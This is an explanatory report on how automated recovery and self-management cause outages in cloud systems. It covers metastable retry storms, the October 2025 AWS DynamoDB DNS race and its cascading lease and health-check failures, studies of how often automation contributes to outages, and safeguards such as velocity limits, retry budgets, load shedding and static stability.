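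Isaacs and colleagues give the example of a server that can process ten requests a second and normally receives five. Callers wait five seconds and retry up to five times. The model predicted that the service would probably slide into failure once about 40 requests were queuing and 30 more were waiting for a retry. In the simulation, they raised demand to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned it to five. The service never recovered when the queue had room for 150 requests, but it did when the queue had room for 35.

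A full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear, three times as long as callers will wait, so the server is always working on abandoned requests. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, so the server answers every queued request in time. The shorter queue turns away more requests during a surge, but it prevents the overload from continuing after the surge ends.

The emulator also failed to recover with the longer queue. However, retries made up a 20 percent larger share of its traffic than the simulation had predicted, and the researchers had not yet found out why. They consider the predictions of little practical use until a stress test confirms them. They had simulated at most three connected services, which is few for a large cloud provider. Their paper appeared in May 2025, five months before an AWS outage that included a congestion phase of this kind.

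*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) defines metastability without relying on overload. It represents a system as a network of queues through which units of work pass in rounds. A state is metastable if a temporary disturbance can lead to it and the system's output can then differ indefinitely from what it would have been without the disturbance. The state is strongly metastable if no later input can undo the difference.

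In one example, a server handles three requests per round, and up to three retries join the queue in each round when more than four requests are waiting. After a single burst of ten requests, the server completes three requests and receives three retries in every round, so the queue never empties, even if no new requests arrive.

They also proved that metastability requires a feedback loop. Without one, a system's output depends only on its most recent inputs, so two copies that receive the same inputs must eventually behave alike, whatever happened to them before. A feedback loop does not always produce metastability, since an ordinary queue contains one and has no metastable states. Their definition covers oscillation, which they had observed in their own data centres but had not found in the earlier literature. It does not require the altered behaviour to be bad, so it also includes harmless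 systems that merely remember a past input, and an engineer would still have to decide which states mattered.

### Proving that a service will recover

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that the order in which a system does its work also matters, so the feedback loop only partly explains why a failure continues. They measure how far each component is from a good state with a number called its potential. The potential is zero in a good state, and the component's own actions never increase it. For a server, the potential is the amount of queued work beyond what it can process in one step. For the program that sends retries, it is the number of unanswered requests above a threshold.

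Each component can bring its own potential to zero if its neighbours behave well. But retries lengthen the server's queue, and the server can spend its time on retries of requests it has already answered. Other requests then stay unanswered, which causes more retries. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call such a cycle a metastable fault. They proved that a system whose components fit their model cannot have a metastable failure without a metastable fault.

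A system with such a cycle can still be safe if it does its work in the right order. The server could keep new requests and retries in separate queues and process the new requests first. Callers would then receive enough useful answers to stop retrying, and the retry queue would empty. Callers could also wait longer before each successive retry, although some would then wait longer for an answer.

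To prove that a service is tolerant, an engineer first builds a simplified model of its queues, resources and messages, and chooses a potential for each component. Simulations from many starting points show whether the potentials fall to zero or keep growing. The engineer then adds rules that postpone harmful actions until the whole system has stabilized, and proves that the system will return to a good state after any disturbance of a specified kind. The proof covers every fault that those disturbances could trigger, including ones nobody has found.

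Farahbakhsh and colleagues applied this to the retry storm and to an incident at a large gaming platform, where the number of active servers in a cluster had oscillated. For the gaming platform, they designed a new cluster manager and proved it tolerant. For a third case, a failing cache, they found that engineers could remove the cycle. These proofs are about models, however, and production services have tens of thousands of lines of code. If an engineer left a feedback loop such as the retry bug in Visual Studio Code out of the skeleton, the proof would not cover it.

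## How did automatic repair bring down AWS in October 2025?

On the night of 19 October 2025, software that maintained the network addresses of an Amazon database deleted those addresses and could not restore them. Engineers restored them by hand in less than three hours. The outage lasted almost twelve more hours because other controllers responded to the missing database, and then to one another, in ways that kept healthy machines out of use.

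The failure occurred in Northern Virginia, in AWS's largest region (a group of data centres). Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that the messaging service Signal stopped working, British taxpayers could not reach their tax office's website, and some internet-connected mattresses became unusable. According to Computer Weekly (2025), the chair of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee asked why the government had not yet added AWS to its list of critical suppliers to the financial sector. The times below are in Pacific time, three hours behind Virginia, to match Amazon's account.

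### The Planner and the Enactors

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates an online service's name into the numerical addresses that computers connect to. In *What is DNS?*, Jacobson (2025) compares it to a phone book and notes that the servers were running during the outage, but other computers could not find them by name.

The database was DynamoDB, which both Amazon's customers and many AWS services use. Requests reach it through hundreds of load balancers in each region. Each load balancer has its own address and a weight that determines its share of the traffic. Machines fail and capacity changes, so AWS updates the addresses automatically.

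AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that two programs manage DynamoDB's DNS records. The Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan listing which ones to use and their weights. An Enactor applies the plan in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. In MAPE-K terms, the Planner monitors, analyses and plans, and the Enactor executes. Three Enactors run independently in separate data-centre zones, so updates can continue if one zone fails.

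Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team gave more detail in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An Enactor builds a complete new set of records and then switches one pointer from the old set to the new one, so it never edits the addresses in use. The old sets remain for a while in case an operator wants to switch back. After applying a plan, an Enactor deletes any set much older than its own to avoid filling Route 53 with old records.

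The Enactors use a lock to take turns. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the DynamoDB team stores its locks in Route 53 because it could not depend on a database it might have to repair. An Enactor that fails to get the lock waits and tries again. The delay is normally harmless because all three Enactors do the same work. DynamoDB has several domain names for different kinds of connection, and each has a separate lock.

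### The race

The designers had considered that a slow Enactor might install a slightly old plan, which the next update would replace. They had not expected one to install a plan old enough for the cleanup to delete. The plan numbers in this sequence are illustrative.

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110, checks once that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts applying it to DynamoDB's names.
2. A fails to get the lock several times in a row and waits after each attempt. The Planner keeps writing newer plans.
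3. Enactor B picks up plan 145, applies it quickly to every name and starts its cleanup.
4. A gets the lock for DynamoDB's main regional name and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. Its earlier check is now out of date.
5. B's cleanup deletes plan 110 because it is many generations older than plan 145. The main name no longer leads to any address.

From 11:48 p.m., computers that looked up DynamoDB received a valid reply containing no addresses. Route 53 worked normally throughout, so APNIC's *Is it really always the DNS?* (2025) classifies the outage as a failure of the automation that managed DNS data, not of DNS itself.

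An Enactor should have corrected the error almost immediately by installing the next plan. But every update also had to set a rollback record, which pointed to the plan previously in use and was meant to speed up recovery. Both changes were part of one transaction, so if one failed, neither took effect. The plan in use no longer existed, and the code could not handle a rollback record that pointed to nothing, so every later update failed and the Enactors could not repair the error.

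### Repairing the record by hand

Gergely (2025), in *How AWS deals with a major outage*, interviewed Gavin McCullagh, an AWS engineer who worked on the incident throughout. By coincidence, a smaller network fault had begun at almost the same moment as DynamoDB's errors. At 11:54 p.m. an automatic triage system found that the errors and a loss of network traffic had started together, and its results suggested that the network was the cause. This was reasonable, because a network fault can easily cut off a database. The engineers concentrated on the network until 12:26 a.m., when a colleague's message made them realize that something larger was wrong.

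DynamoDB's team was receiving hundreds of alarms, and the engineers needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. The plans' long machine-generated identifiers were also hard for tired people to tell apart. By 12:38 a.m. the engineers had identified the DNS records as the source of the outage.

Amazon's engineers had never had to overwrite these DNS records by hand, because the automation had always done it, and many of their tools relied on the Enactors. McCullagh calls this the automation paradox. Seven DynamoDB engineers joined the call, including some who had built the Enactor, which is evidence against The Register's theory that Amazon had lost the people who understood the system.

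At 1:15 a.m. the engineers forced the correct addresses into AWS's internal network, which brought back several internal services, including the one that checks users' permissions. To fix the public name, they stopped the automation so it could not interfere, deleted the broken pointer and replaced it with one to a backup set of records. The addresses were back at 2:25 a.m., but some computers had stored the empty reply, so customers reconnected gradually over the next 15 minutes.

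### Idle servers that customers could not use

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, has a controller called the DropletWorkflow Manager that keeps a lease on every physical server. It renews each lease by checking the server's state every few minutes. The leases ensure that EC2's records are updated when somebody shuts down or restarts a virtual machine.

These checks needed DynamoDB and began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Over the next two and a half hours, the leases gradually expired. Virtual machines that were already running continued normally. But the manager does not place new ones on a server without a lease, so customers who tried to start a machine got an insufficient capacity error, even though the servers were there.

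When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to set up all the missing leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It was a metastable failure, because the recovery work kept the manager overloaded even after the database was working again.

Amazon published no figures for the queue, but the queue could have got stuck like the queue of abandoned retries in the earlier example. Suppose the manager can set up ten leases a second, an attempt expires after five minutes, and 9,000 servers need a lease at once. The first 3,000 get one. The other 6,000 attempts expire, but the manager still spends ten minutes processing them. By then the servers' new attempts have expired too, so none of the remaining servers ever gets a lease. If engineers empty the queue and admit 3,000 attempts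 at a time, the remaining 6,000 servers get their leases in ten minutes.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several remedies before 4:14 a.m., when they began limiting incoming requests and restarting selected manager hosts. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease.

This moved the congestion to the next system, Network Manager, which sends each new virtual machine the settings it needs to communicate with others. It now had a large backlog of machines that had started or shut down during the outage. From 6:21 a.m. the settings arrived late, so customers could start a machine but could not reach it over the network. Engineers reduced the load, and the delays ended at 10:36 a.m. They removed the last limits on requests at 1:50 p.m.

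### Health checks on machines that were not ready

A separate health-check system tests the nodes of AWS customers' Network Load Balancers and the machines behind them, and takes failing ones out of DNS. That morning, it brought new machines into service before their network settings had arrived. Checks then failed even when the nodes and the machines behind them were healthy, so the system removed them from DNS and put them back when a later check succeeded.

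This is the flapping described earlier, but here the repeated changes also overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity in whole zones out of service. Customers got connection errors if their machines in the other zones could not carry all the traffic.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers disabled the automatic failover, all the healthy capacity returned, and the errors ended. They switched failover back on at 2:09 p.m., once EC2 had recovered.

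From 7:04 a.m., the health-check failures also caused AWS to terminate some of the machines used by Lambda, its service for running customers' programs on demand. Losing machines usually matters little because replacements are easy to start, but EC2 launches were still failing, so Lambda remained short of capacity until 11:27 a.m. Its engineers held back less urgent work to keep the rest running.

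Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, had a similar problem with its own repairs. Its automation replaces a cluster's machines when their login credentials expire without renewal. The replacement jobs could not get new machines, and customers could not query the clusters while the jobs waited. Engineers stopped the backlog of jobs from growing at 6:45 a.m. but did not restore the last clusters until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the official end of the outage.

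| Controller | Information it acted on | Action | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactor A | Its plan was the newer one when it checked | Installed the plan | A much newer plan was already in use |
| Enactor B's cleanup | Plan 110 was many generations old | Deleted the plan | Plan 110 had just come into use |
| DropletWorkflow Manager | The server had no current lease | Placed no new machines there | The server was available |
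| Health-check system | A check had failed | Removed the node or machine from DNS | Network settings were late |
| Zone failover | Health checks were delayed | Took the zone's capacity out of service | Much of that capacity was healthy |
| Redshift's automation | A cluster's credentials had expired | Began replacing its machines | EC2 could not supply new ones |

Each of these actions is normally sensible. A server without a lease may be in a state that EC2's records do not show, so it is safer not to put a customer's machine on it. A machine that does not answer a health check usually cannot answer customers either. But the last three controllers also relied on the assumption that other machines in the region could take over or that EC2 could supply new ones.

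The support website failed because of a different assumption. It moved to another region as planned, and it could bypass the account information system if that system did not respond. But the system responded with invalid data, so the website blocked legitimate customers until 2:40 a.m.

### What Amazon switched off and changed

Engineers made many of the repairs by stopping or slowing automation. Besides the load balancers' failover and Redshift's replacement jobs, they switched off the Planner and the Enactors in every region, finishing at 5:38 a.m., because the same race could have happened anywhere. Without the automation, the last good plan stays in place, but nobody can easily add capacity. Howard considered this acceptable because DynamoDB's team plans capacity weeks or months ahead.

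The team had a tested fix for the race by 22 October. By 28 October, they had deployed it in all regions and the automation was running again. To check the fix, the engineers wrote a formal model of the system in TLA+, a language for describing every state a system can reach. They used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to help build the model and compare it with the code in production. They found that the original design was correct and that small later changes to the code had introduced the race. The engineers had to check the assistant's findings, because some of the differences it reported were deliberate simplifications in the model, and its first search of the logs identified an effect of the outage as the cause.

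AWS announced other changes to address the later phases of the outage. A velocity control will limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a zone failover. New tests will exercise the DropletWorkflow Manager's recovery process, which existing scale tests had not covered adequately. The system that sends out network settings will accept less work when its queue is long.

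DynamoDB's team is also dividing the database into cells, each with its own DNS name and its own Planner and Enactors, so that a similar error would affect only part of a region. This takes time because customers have to update their software to use the new names. Howard also mentioned the idea of a slow lane for routine changes. Most plans came from capacity changes that could have waited hours, and with fewer plans the race would not have occurred. But then only emergencies would use the fast lane, so engineers could not be sure it would work when they needed it.

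### Ordinary race or emergent failure?

The programming error behind the first phase was ordinary in many respects. Gupta (2025), in *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*, attributes it to the assumption that a program will run fast enough, which distributed systems students learn early to avoid. Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, identifies a well-known type of flaw, in which a program checks a condition and acts on the result after the condition has changed.

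In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) reproduced the failure in a simplified model with only one Planner and two Enactors. Spin, which Kivi also uses to check Kubernetes configurations, found a sequence that led to the failure after storing about 23,000 states. In that sequence, the faster Enactor installed plan 4 and deleted plans 1 and 2, the slower one installed plan 3, and the faster one then deleted plan 3 as well. The failure disappeared when Younas made the critical steps run without interruption. Demirbas's first model treated an Enactor's work as a single step and contained no race. The race appeared when Demirbas split the work into receiving, applying and cleaning up. A real Enactor works in separate steps so that slow updates do not hold up everything else.

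A failure that such a small model can reproduce is not emergent by Mogul's definition, even though testing one Enactor alone would never have revealed it. The models do not prove that the race was easy to find, because Younas and Demirbas knew what they were looking for. Howard said that ordinary tests could run a million times without producing the right timing. A formal model of the original design would also have missed the race, because that design was correct.

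Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) supports the other reading. The first phase involved five mechanisms that engineers had added for reliability: several Enactors, the lock, the cleanup, the transactions and the rollback record. Their interaction explains why a brief error became a long outage. Without the cleanup, an old plan would have been used briefly and then replaced. Without the rollback record, the next update would have restored the addresses. But all five were part of one small system maintained by one team, which could have examined them together.

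The lease collapse is an intermediate case. It needed only one controller, its queue and a large number of expired leases, and a realistic recovery test might have revealed it. The load-balancer phase is much better evidence of an emergent failure. Network Manager was slow but working, the health checks correctly detected that something was unreachable, and the failover worked as designed. Tests of each system under normal conditions would have found nothing wrong. Amazon has not published how much of the health-check system's load came from the flapping, so outsiders cannot tell how strong that feedback loop was.

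About 82 percent of the official duration came after DynamoDB's addresses were back. The later phases mattered somewhat less than that share suggests, because the first phase cut off more services and engineers kept some of the limits in place as a precaution. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025) quotes the consultant Yan Cui, who calls the race the root cause and the DNS failure its first symptom. That is true of the first phase, but by Bronson and colleagues' distinction, the race only triggered the lease collapse. A power cut or a faulty update that made DynamoDB unavailable for as long could have led to the same congestion.

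## How often does self-management cause serious failures?

Nobody has measured how often self-management causes serious failures. The available figures range from under 2 percent of downtime on the US telephone network in the early 1990s to more than a quarter of major outages at AWS over about a decade. These figures count different things, and none of them includes the repairs that worked.

### Hochstein's conjecture

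Lorin Hochstein, a reliability engineer who has worked at Netflix and Airbnb, made the boldest claim about frequency in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail*, a 2017 post on the blog Surfing Complexity. Hochstein conjectured that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a manual action meant to limit a minor incident or unexpected behaviour by a subsystem whose main purpose is to improve reliability.

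Hochstein gave three examples, all from Amazon. In October 2012, a program that monitored the health of storage servers had a memory leak, failing to release memory it no longer needed. In September 2015, healthy storage servers behind DynamoDB took themselves out of service by following a procedure that Hochstein presumed was for fault tolerance. In February 2017, someone investigating a slow billing system caused an outage of S3, Amazon's main storage service.

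Three chosen examples explain the conjecture but can't show that it holds for most major incidents. In a later interview with Stiefel, *Failure As a Means to Build Resilient Software Systems*, Hochstein said that nearly every public account of a large Amazon outage fitted the pattern. Huang and colleagues' survey of metastable failures allows a rough check. They attributed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages to metastable failures, including the 2015 outage, and retries helped sustain all four. If the 2012 and 2017 outages were also among the 15, at least six fit the conjecture, two short of a majority. The true number could be higher, because a faulty health check or failover can cause an outage without a lasting feedback loop.

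The word "involve" makes the conjecture hard to refute. Almost every large service has health checks, spare copies and retries, so investigators will usually find a mechanism that did something unexpected. A stricter test is whether the outage would have been avoided, or much shorter, without that mechanism. The AWS outage of October 2025 passes this test because, without the rollback record, the next update would have restored DynamoDB's addresses.

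The conjecture also doesn't match self-management exactly, because it includes mistakes people make during repairs and leaves out automation that has some other purpose. Cloudflare's job deleted unwanted addresses, Google's quota system allocated resources, and the Microsoft job that stopped GitHub's virtual machines enforced a security rule. All three caused serious outages at companies whose services are normally very reliable.

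### What the surveys counted

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, collected 1,247 news articles and company reports on 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. They found that many outages happened despite backups because the software didn't detect the fault, didn't switch over correctly, or switched to a backup that didn't work.

Sometimes the recovery did damage. In a 2015 outage of Google's App Engine, an automatic defence against attacks diverted some of the heavy traffic to a test that checks whether users are human. Client programs responded with more retries, which added to the load. In other cases the recovery didn't help, as when backup generators failed to start. Those outages would have happened without automatic recovery, so they are not evidence that self-management causes failures.

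Gunawi and colleagues did not count these two kinds of case separately. They listed flawed recovery as one of four sources of excess load, which contributed to 31 outages, but faulty recovery code also appears under other headings, such as bugs and power failures. They found no stated cause for 355 of the 597 outages. Their sample also favours popular services, whose outages are more likely to make the news.

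Definitions can greatly change such counts. Gunawi and colleagues put human error at 4 percent of the causes they identified, using the label only when a source explicitly supported it, while Gupta cites an estimate of 85 percent for data-centre outages. Gunawi and colleagues also describe a faulty upgrade script at Dropbox that reinstalled machines holding live data. Analysts could reasonably classify that as either an automation failure or a mistake by the person who wrote the script.

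Google's internal records are more detailed than news articles. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analysed all 103 reports that Google's staff had written on large network failures over two years. In nearly 70 cases, a management operation such as an upgrade was in progress on the part of the network that failed. But people planned these operations and carried out many of the steps, so this figure is better evidence of the danger of changing a network than of the danger of self-management. The reports also don't give a failure rate. Google scheduled 58 such operations in a typical week, but its staff reported only the first failure of each kind, and some automated operations were never recorded.

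Govindan and colleagues judged that partial automation had generally made Google's network more available but could also cause large failures. In one case, a script for upgrading control software cut off a cluster of machines from both of Google's long-distance networks. Engineers had recently changed how network links were grouped, which required the script to disconnect and reconnect them in a different order. In another case, a bug made some addresses appear to belong to two clusters. A traffic controller treated this as the failure of an entire long-distance network, moved that network's traffic from several cities to the other network, and overloaded it.

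*Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) is the study that comes closest to classifying incidents by the part automation played. Nash runs the VOID, a public collection of more than 10,000 software incident reports, and searched it for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "retry storm". Nash kept 189 of the 459 reports found and recorded whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped to solve it. People had to intervene in 75 percent of the incidents.

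This doesn't mean that automation caused three quarters of the incidents. An automatic alarm that correctly summons an engineer is automation, and the engineer then has to intervene. Companies also seldom publish reports on problems their software fixed within seconds, so a collection of reports will contain mostly incidents that needed people.

### Repairs that nobody reports

All these samples have the same selection problem. When a health check removes a dead server and customers notice nothing, nobody writes an outage report. Outage reports therefore can't show whether automatic repair does more harm than good, even if automation contributed to every outage they describe.

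Suppose a service has 100 faults a year, each of which would cause an outage without automatic repair. The repair system fixes most of them but causes two outages of its own.

| Automatic repair | Outages from unrepaired faults | Outages caused by the repair system | Total | Share caused by the repair system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Fixes 90% of faults | 10 | 2 | 12 | 17% |
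| Fixes 99% of faults | 1 | 2 | 3 | 67% |

When the repair system improves from 90 to 99 percent, the service has a quarter as many outages, but the repair system now causes most of them. This is a simple reason to expect Hochstein's conjecture to hold for very reliable systems. If it does, that may only be because automation has eliminated most of the other outages.

The size of the outages matters as well. In the last row, the repair system prevents 99 outages and causes two, so it does net harm only if each of the two is about 50 times as bad as an ordinary one. That is quite possible, since a failed server might inconvenience a few customers for several minutes, while the AWS outage of October 2025 affected a whole region for almost 15 hours. To find out whether its automation does net harm, a company would need to know how many faults the automation had repaired and how much damage each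 would otherwise have done.

A company's internal figures can mislead in the opposite direction. Brooker pointed out that the daily error rate shows the benefit of retries but not the rare outages they prolong. Outsiders have even less data. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) notes that cloud services have no standard reliability evaluation, whereas US agencies investigate the safety of cars.

Engineers who see the successful repairs generally think automation is worth having. Isaacs and colleagues, who studied metastable failures at AWS, describe failures that do not recover transparently as rare. Speaking to Stiefel, Hochstein compared health checks and load balancers to seat belts, airbags and anti-lock brakes, which also make a car more complicated, and called the added complexity "a good trade-off". RTInsights' *In an Age of Hyper Automation* describes a survey in which 42 percent of IT managers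 named human error as a cause of major incidents and only one in ten named automation error. The people who ran the survey thought proper automation could have prevented up to 43 percent of major incidents. These are opinions, some from people who build or run the automation, but they draw on experience that outage reports leave out.

### The US telephone network

Telephone outages provide better evidence because, from 1992, US telephone companies had to notify the Federal Communications Commission of every outage that affected more than 30,000 customers. In *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network*, Kuhn (1997) classified the reports from April 1992 to March 1994. Downtime in the table is the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the outage.

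| Cause | Outages | Average length in minutes | Share of downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | 18 | 1,124 | 44% |
| Acts of nature | 32 | 828 | 18% |
| Errors by outsiders, such as cutting a cable | 73 | 360 | 14% |
| Errors by company staff | 77 | 149 | 14% |
| Hardware | 56 | 160 | 7% |
| Software in recovery mode | 31 | 87 | 1.5% |
| Software in normal operation | 13 | 188 | 0.6% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 456 | 0.6% |

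Telephone switch software was especially likely to fail during recovery. Of the 44 software outages, 31, or 70 percent, happened in recovery mode, although switches spent most of their time in normal operation. About half the code in a switch existed to detect and correct errors, so if all code were equally likely to fail, about half of the outages would have come from that code. Some of the 31 outages may have started with the fault that made recovery necessary, so the recovery code was not necessarily to blame for all of them.

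But these 31 outages caused only 1.5 percent of the downtime, and they were less than half as long on average as software outages in normal operation. According to Kuhn, the network was available more than 99.999 percent of the time, partly because of its recovery software. He concluded that such software can add more reliability than its complexity takes away. Operators also helped, since they monitored the switches around the clock, could change their software remotely, and often ended an outage by restarting a switch.

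But two years is a short period for judging rare disasters. Kuhn's data begin more than two years after the AT&T failure of January 1990, when switches kept making one another reset for nine hours, so they exclude it. A single nine-hour failure affecting ten million customers would have raised the share of downtime in recovery mode from 1.5 to about 25 percent. Kuhn also had no similar network without automatic recovery for comparison.

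The result may not apply to cloud services either. Kuhn attributed much of the network's reliability to loose coupling, which let calls take many routes around a broken switch. In October 2025, many AWS services in Northern Virginia depended on the same database and had no alternative to it.

### Few tests on live systems

Academic research has not filled this gap, as it has produced little evidence from systems in commercial use. *Self-Adaptive Systems* (Wong, Wagner and Treude, 2021) reviewed 293 papers published between 1990 and 2020 on self-adaptive software, a field that includes autonomic computing. Only 23 were mainly empirical studies. In several categories of paper, case studies outnumbered simulations by about 60 to 40, which the reviewers found encouraging.

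A case study need not involve a live service, though. One that the reviewers single out used Znn.com, a model news website that researchers built for experiments. The reviewers used a separate label, "industrial", for real-world evaluation, and applied it to almost none of the papers. They also cite an earlier review in which Weyns and colleagues urged researchers to publish their methods, tools and data and to discuss limitations more fully.

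The review probably understates how much is known about production systems. Its main search covered only papers whose titles contain a word beginning with "self-" or "autonom", which would exclude the studies by Govindan and Gunawi. Engineers at large companies often publish at conferences on networks or operating systems and don't describe their software as self-adaptive.

Some recent work still relies on artificial conditions. *When Web Apps Heal Themselves* (2026) tested a MAPE-K controller on web applications with faults such as memory leaks and lost database connections. The controller detected and repaired these faults well, but the researchers had chosen them and had not yet tested the controller in distributed production systems. *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities* (2026) simulated common cloud failures, which distorted autoscalers' measurements enough that the autoscalers allocated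 the wrong amount of capacity. The simulations did not cover cascading failures or outages in several regions, so they can't show how often an autoscaler's mistake becomes a serious outage.

Tests on live systems also have limits. Hochstein worked on Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a program that deliberately shuts down virtual machines so that engineers have to build services that survive the loss. In the interview with Stiefel, Hochstein said that such experiments typically introduce one fault at a time, while real incidents result from several events together, and there are too many possible combinations to test. Software upgrades are also hard to test realistically. They contributed to 54 of the outages that Gunawi and colleagues studied, and developers had often tested the new software offline, where the other systems it would disrupt were not running.

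## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

The best-supported safeguards limit how much work an overloaded service accepts or keep spare capacity running before anything fails. Most of the others are supported only by engineering arguments and the fact that companies adopted them after an outage. Nearly all of them block or delay some useful actions as well as blocking harmful ones.

### Limits on what automation may remove

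Velocity control gives people time to notice a wrong decision, though it doesn't prevent one. It limits the damage to at most the permitted rate of change multiplied by the time until somebody stops the automation.

Suppose a service has 200 servers and needs 150 of them. Every ten minutes, a controller may remove a limited number of servers that fail a health check. In a false alarm, all 200 healthy servers fail the check, and an engineer stops the controller and restores the servers after 30 minutes. In a real fault, 40 servers return an error for every request. The table gives the losses in minutes of traffic, so losing half of all requests for ten minutes counts as five minutes.

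| Servers the controller may remove every 10 minutes | Loss in the false alarm | Time until all 40 bad servers are gone | Loss in the real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 30 | 0 minutes | 0 |
| 40 | 6.7 | 0 minutes | 0 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 10 minutes | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 minutes | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 70 minutes | 7.6 |

A limit of five protects the service completely from the false alarm but leaves bad servers running for more than an hour. A limit of 20 is the best of these if false alarms and real faults are equally common, but 40 is better if there are ten real faults for every false alarm. Engineers therefore can't choose a good limit without some idea of how often their health checks are wrong.

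Requiring a minimum number of servers in service works better in this example. If the controller must keep at least 150, it can remove the 40 bad ones immediately, and the false alarm causes no shortage by itself, however long it lasts. But the false alarm uses up all the spare capacity, so one more broken server does cause a shortage. If 80 servers are really bad, the minimum keeps 30 of them in service, and they fail a fifth of all requests. Removing those 30 would hardly help, because the other 120 can carry only four fifths of the load, though it would matter a great deal if the bad servers were corrupting data.

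No number of deletions is small enough to be safe, because every wrong one harms somebody. Cloudflare's cleanup job withdrew about 22 prefixes a minute for 50 minutes. Limited to one a minute, it would have withdrawn about 50 instead of 1,100. A legitimate batch of 300 would have taken five hours at that rate, but the delay matters little for prefixes nobody wants any more.

Reddit, Google and Cloudflare decided to add limits of this kind after accidents, as did AWS for its load balancers after its October 2025 accident. These decisions show that the investigating engineers thought such limits would have helped, which is weaker evidence than a record of how the limits perform.

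### Holding the last good state

A controller that loses its data can often leave the service as it was. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* explains how EC2 does this. EC2's control plane makes changes, such as starting a virtual machine, while its data plane runs the machines and carries their traffic. Each physical server keeps its own copy of the routing information it needs. If the control plane fails, the server may not receive updates about new machines or firewall rules, but existing traffic continues. During the October 2025 outage, virtual machines that were already running stayed up.

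Old information is usually much better than none. If 1 percent of the addresses on a list change every hour, the list is about 5 percent wrong after five hours and half wrong after almost three days. An empty list, like the one DynamoDB's automation left behind, is useless immediately.

Permissions are different, because a single outdated entry can admit someone whose access the owner has withdrawn. Google's login service therefore rejects requests when its account data is out of date. In 2020, this rule turned a quota error into a 47-minute outage. Engineers have to decide how old each kind of data may become. They also need to test whether the last state was good, or the controller may preserve a mistake.

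### Retry budgets, circuit breakers and load shedding

A retry budget limits a caller's retries to a fixed share of its new requests. The service with the two-second stall could process 1,000 requests a second and received only 700 new ones, but retries raised the load to 2,800 and kept the service from recovering. With a budget of 10 percent, at most 770 requests a second would arrive, and the queue would clear about seven seconds after the stall ended.

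The budget makes almost no difference on an ordinary day, when one attempt in 100 fails, but it causes more requests to fail during a partial fault. Suppose a fifth of all attempts fail at random, for reasons unrelated to load. Without the budget, allowing three retries would reduce the failures to 0.16 percent of requests and raise the load to only 874 attempts a second, which the service can handle. With the budget, 12 percent of requests would fail.

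Retry budgets are especially useful when several layers of software retry independently. Three layers that each allow three retries can turn one request into 64 attempts, while three layers with 10 percent budgets increase the load by at most a third. But budgets work only if the callers' software follows them, and GitHub could not correct the faulty editors on its users' computers during the August 2026 outage.

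A circuit breaker in the caller's software stops all calls to another service when too many of them fail, then lets a trial call through after a pause. (Cloudflare's planned breaker stops configuration changes instead.) In a training video, AWS recommends circuit breakers for isolating the faulty part of a system. But a crude breaker can make a failure larger. If a database has ten equal parts and one fails, a breaker that stops calls at a 10 percent error rate also cuts callers off from the nine healthy parts.

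Load shedding protects a server from callers it does not control. The server rejects requests it could not answer in time, usually by limiting its queue to fewer requests than it can process before callers give up. In a simulation by Isaacs and colleagues, a server recovered from a surge with a queue this short but not with a longer one. Engineers used load shedding to end more than half of the metastable failures in Huang and colleagues' survey.

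Rejecting a request also takes work. If it takes a tenth as much work as answering one, the server facing 2,800 attempts a second can still answer 800, which is enough for its 700 new requests. At 10,000 attempts a second, rejections would use all its capacity. The server also has to keep answering health checks while it sheds other traffic. Otherwise the load balancer will remove it for being busy and send its traffic to the remaining servers.

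### Spare capacity that is already running

Amazon's engineers call a service statically stable if it keeps working without making changes when something it depends on fails. For a service spread over three data-centre zones, AWS provides 50 percent more capacity than the load requires. If the service needs 300 servers, it runs 150 in each zone. When one zone fails, the load balancer sends its traffic to the other two, which can handle it without new servers.

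The cost depends on the number of zones. The same service would need 600 servers in two zones but only 360 in six. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* acknowledges that running fewer servers and starting new ones after a failure is cheaper. But in a large failure, that plan needs a working control plane and enough free machines in the other zones. AWS also warns that control planes are more complicated than data planes and more likely to malfunction when the rest of the system is having problems.

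The outage of October 2025 is good evidence for keeping spare machines running. For hours, customers could not start new virtual machines, but those who already had enough did not need to. Spare machines did not help services that relied on DynamoDB, however, because the database had failed across the whole region.

Another controller can also undo this protection. Each server normally carries only two thirds of the load it can handle, so an autoscaler with a higher utilization target will remove the spare capacity. Growth in demand uses it up more slowly. If demand rises by 10 percent and nobody adds servers, two zones can no longer carry the full load, but the shortage stays hidden until a zone fails.

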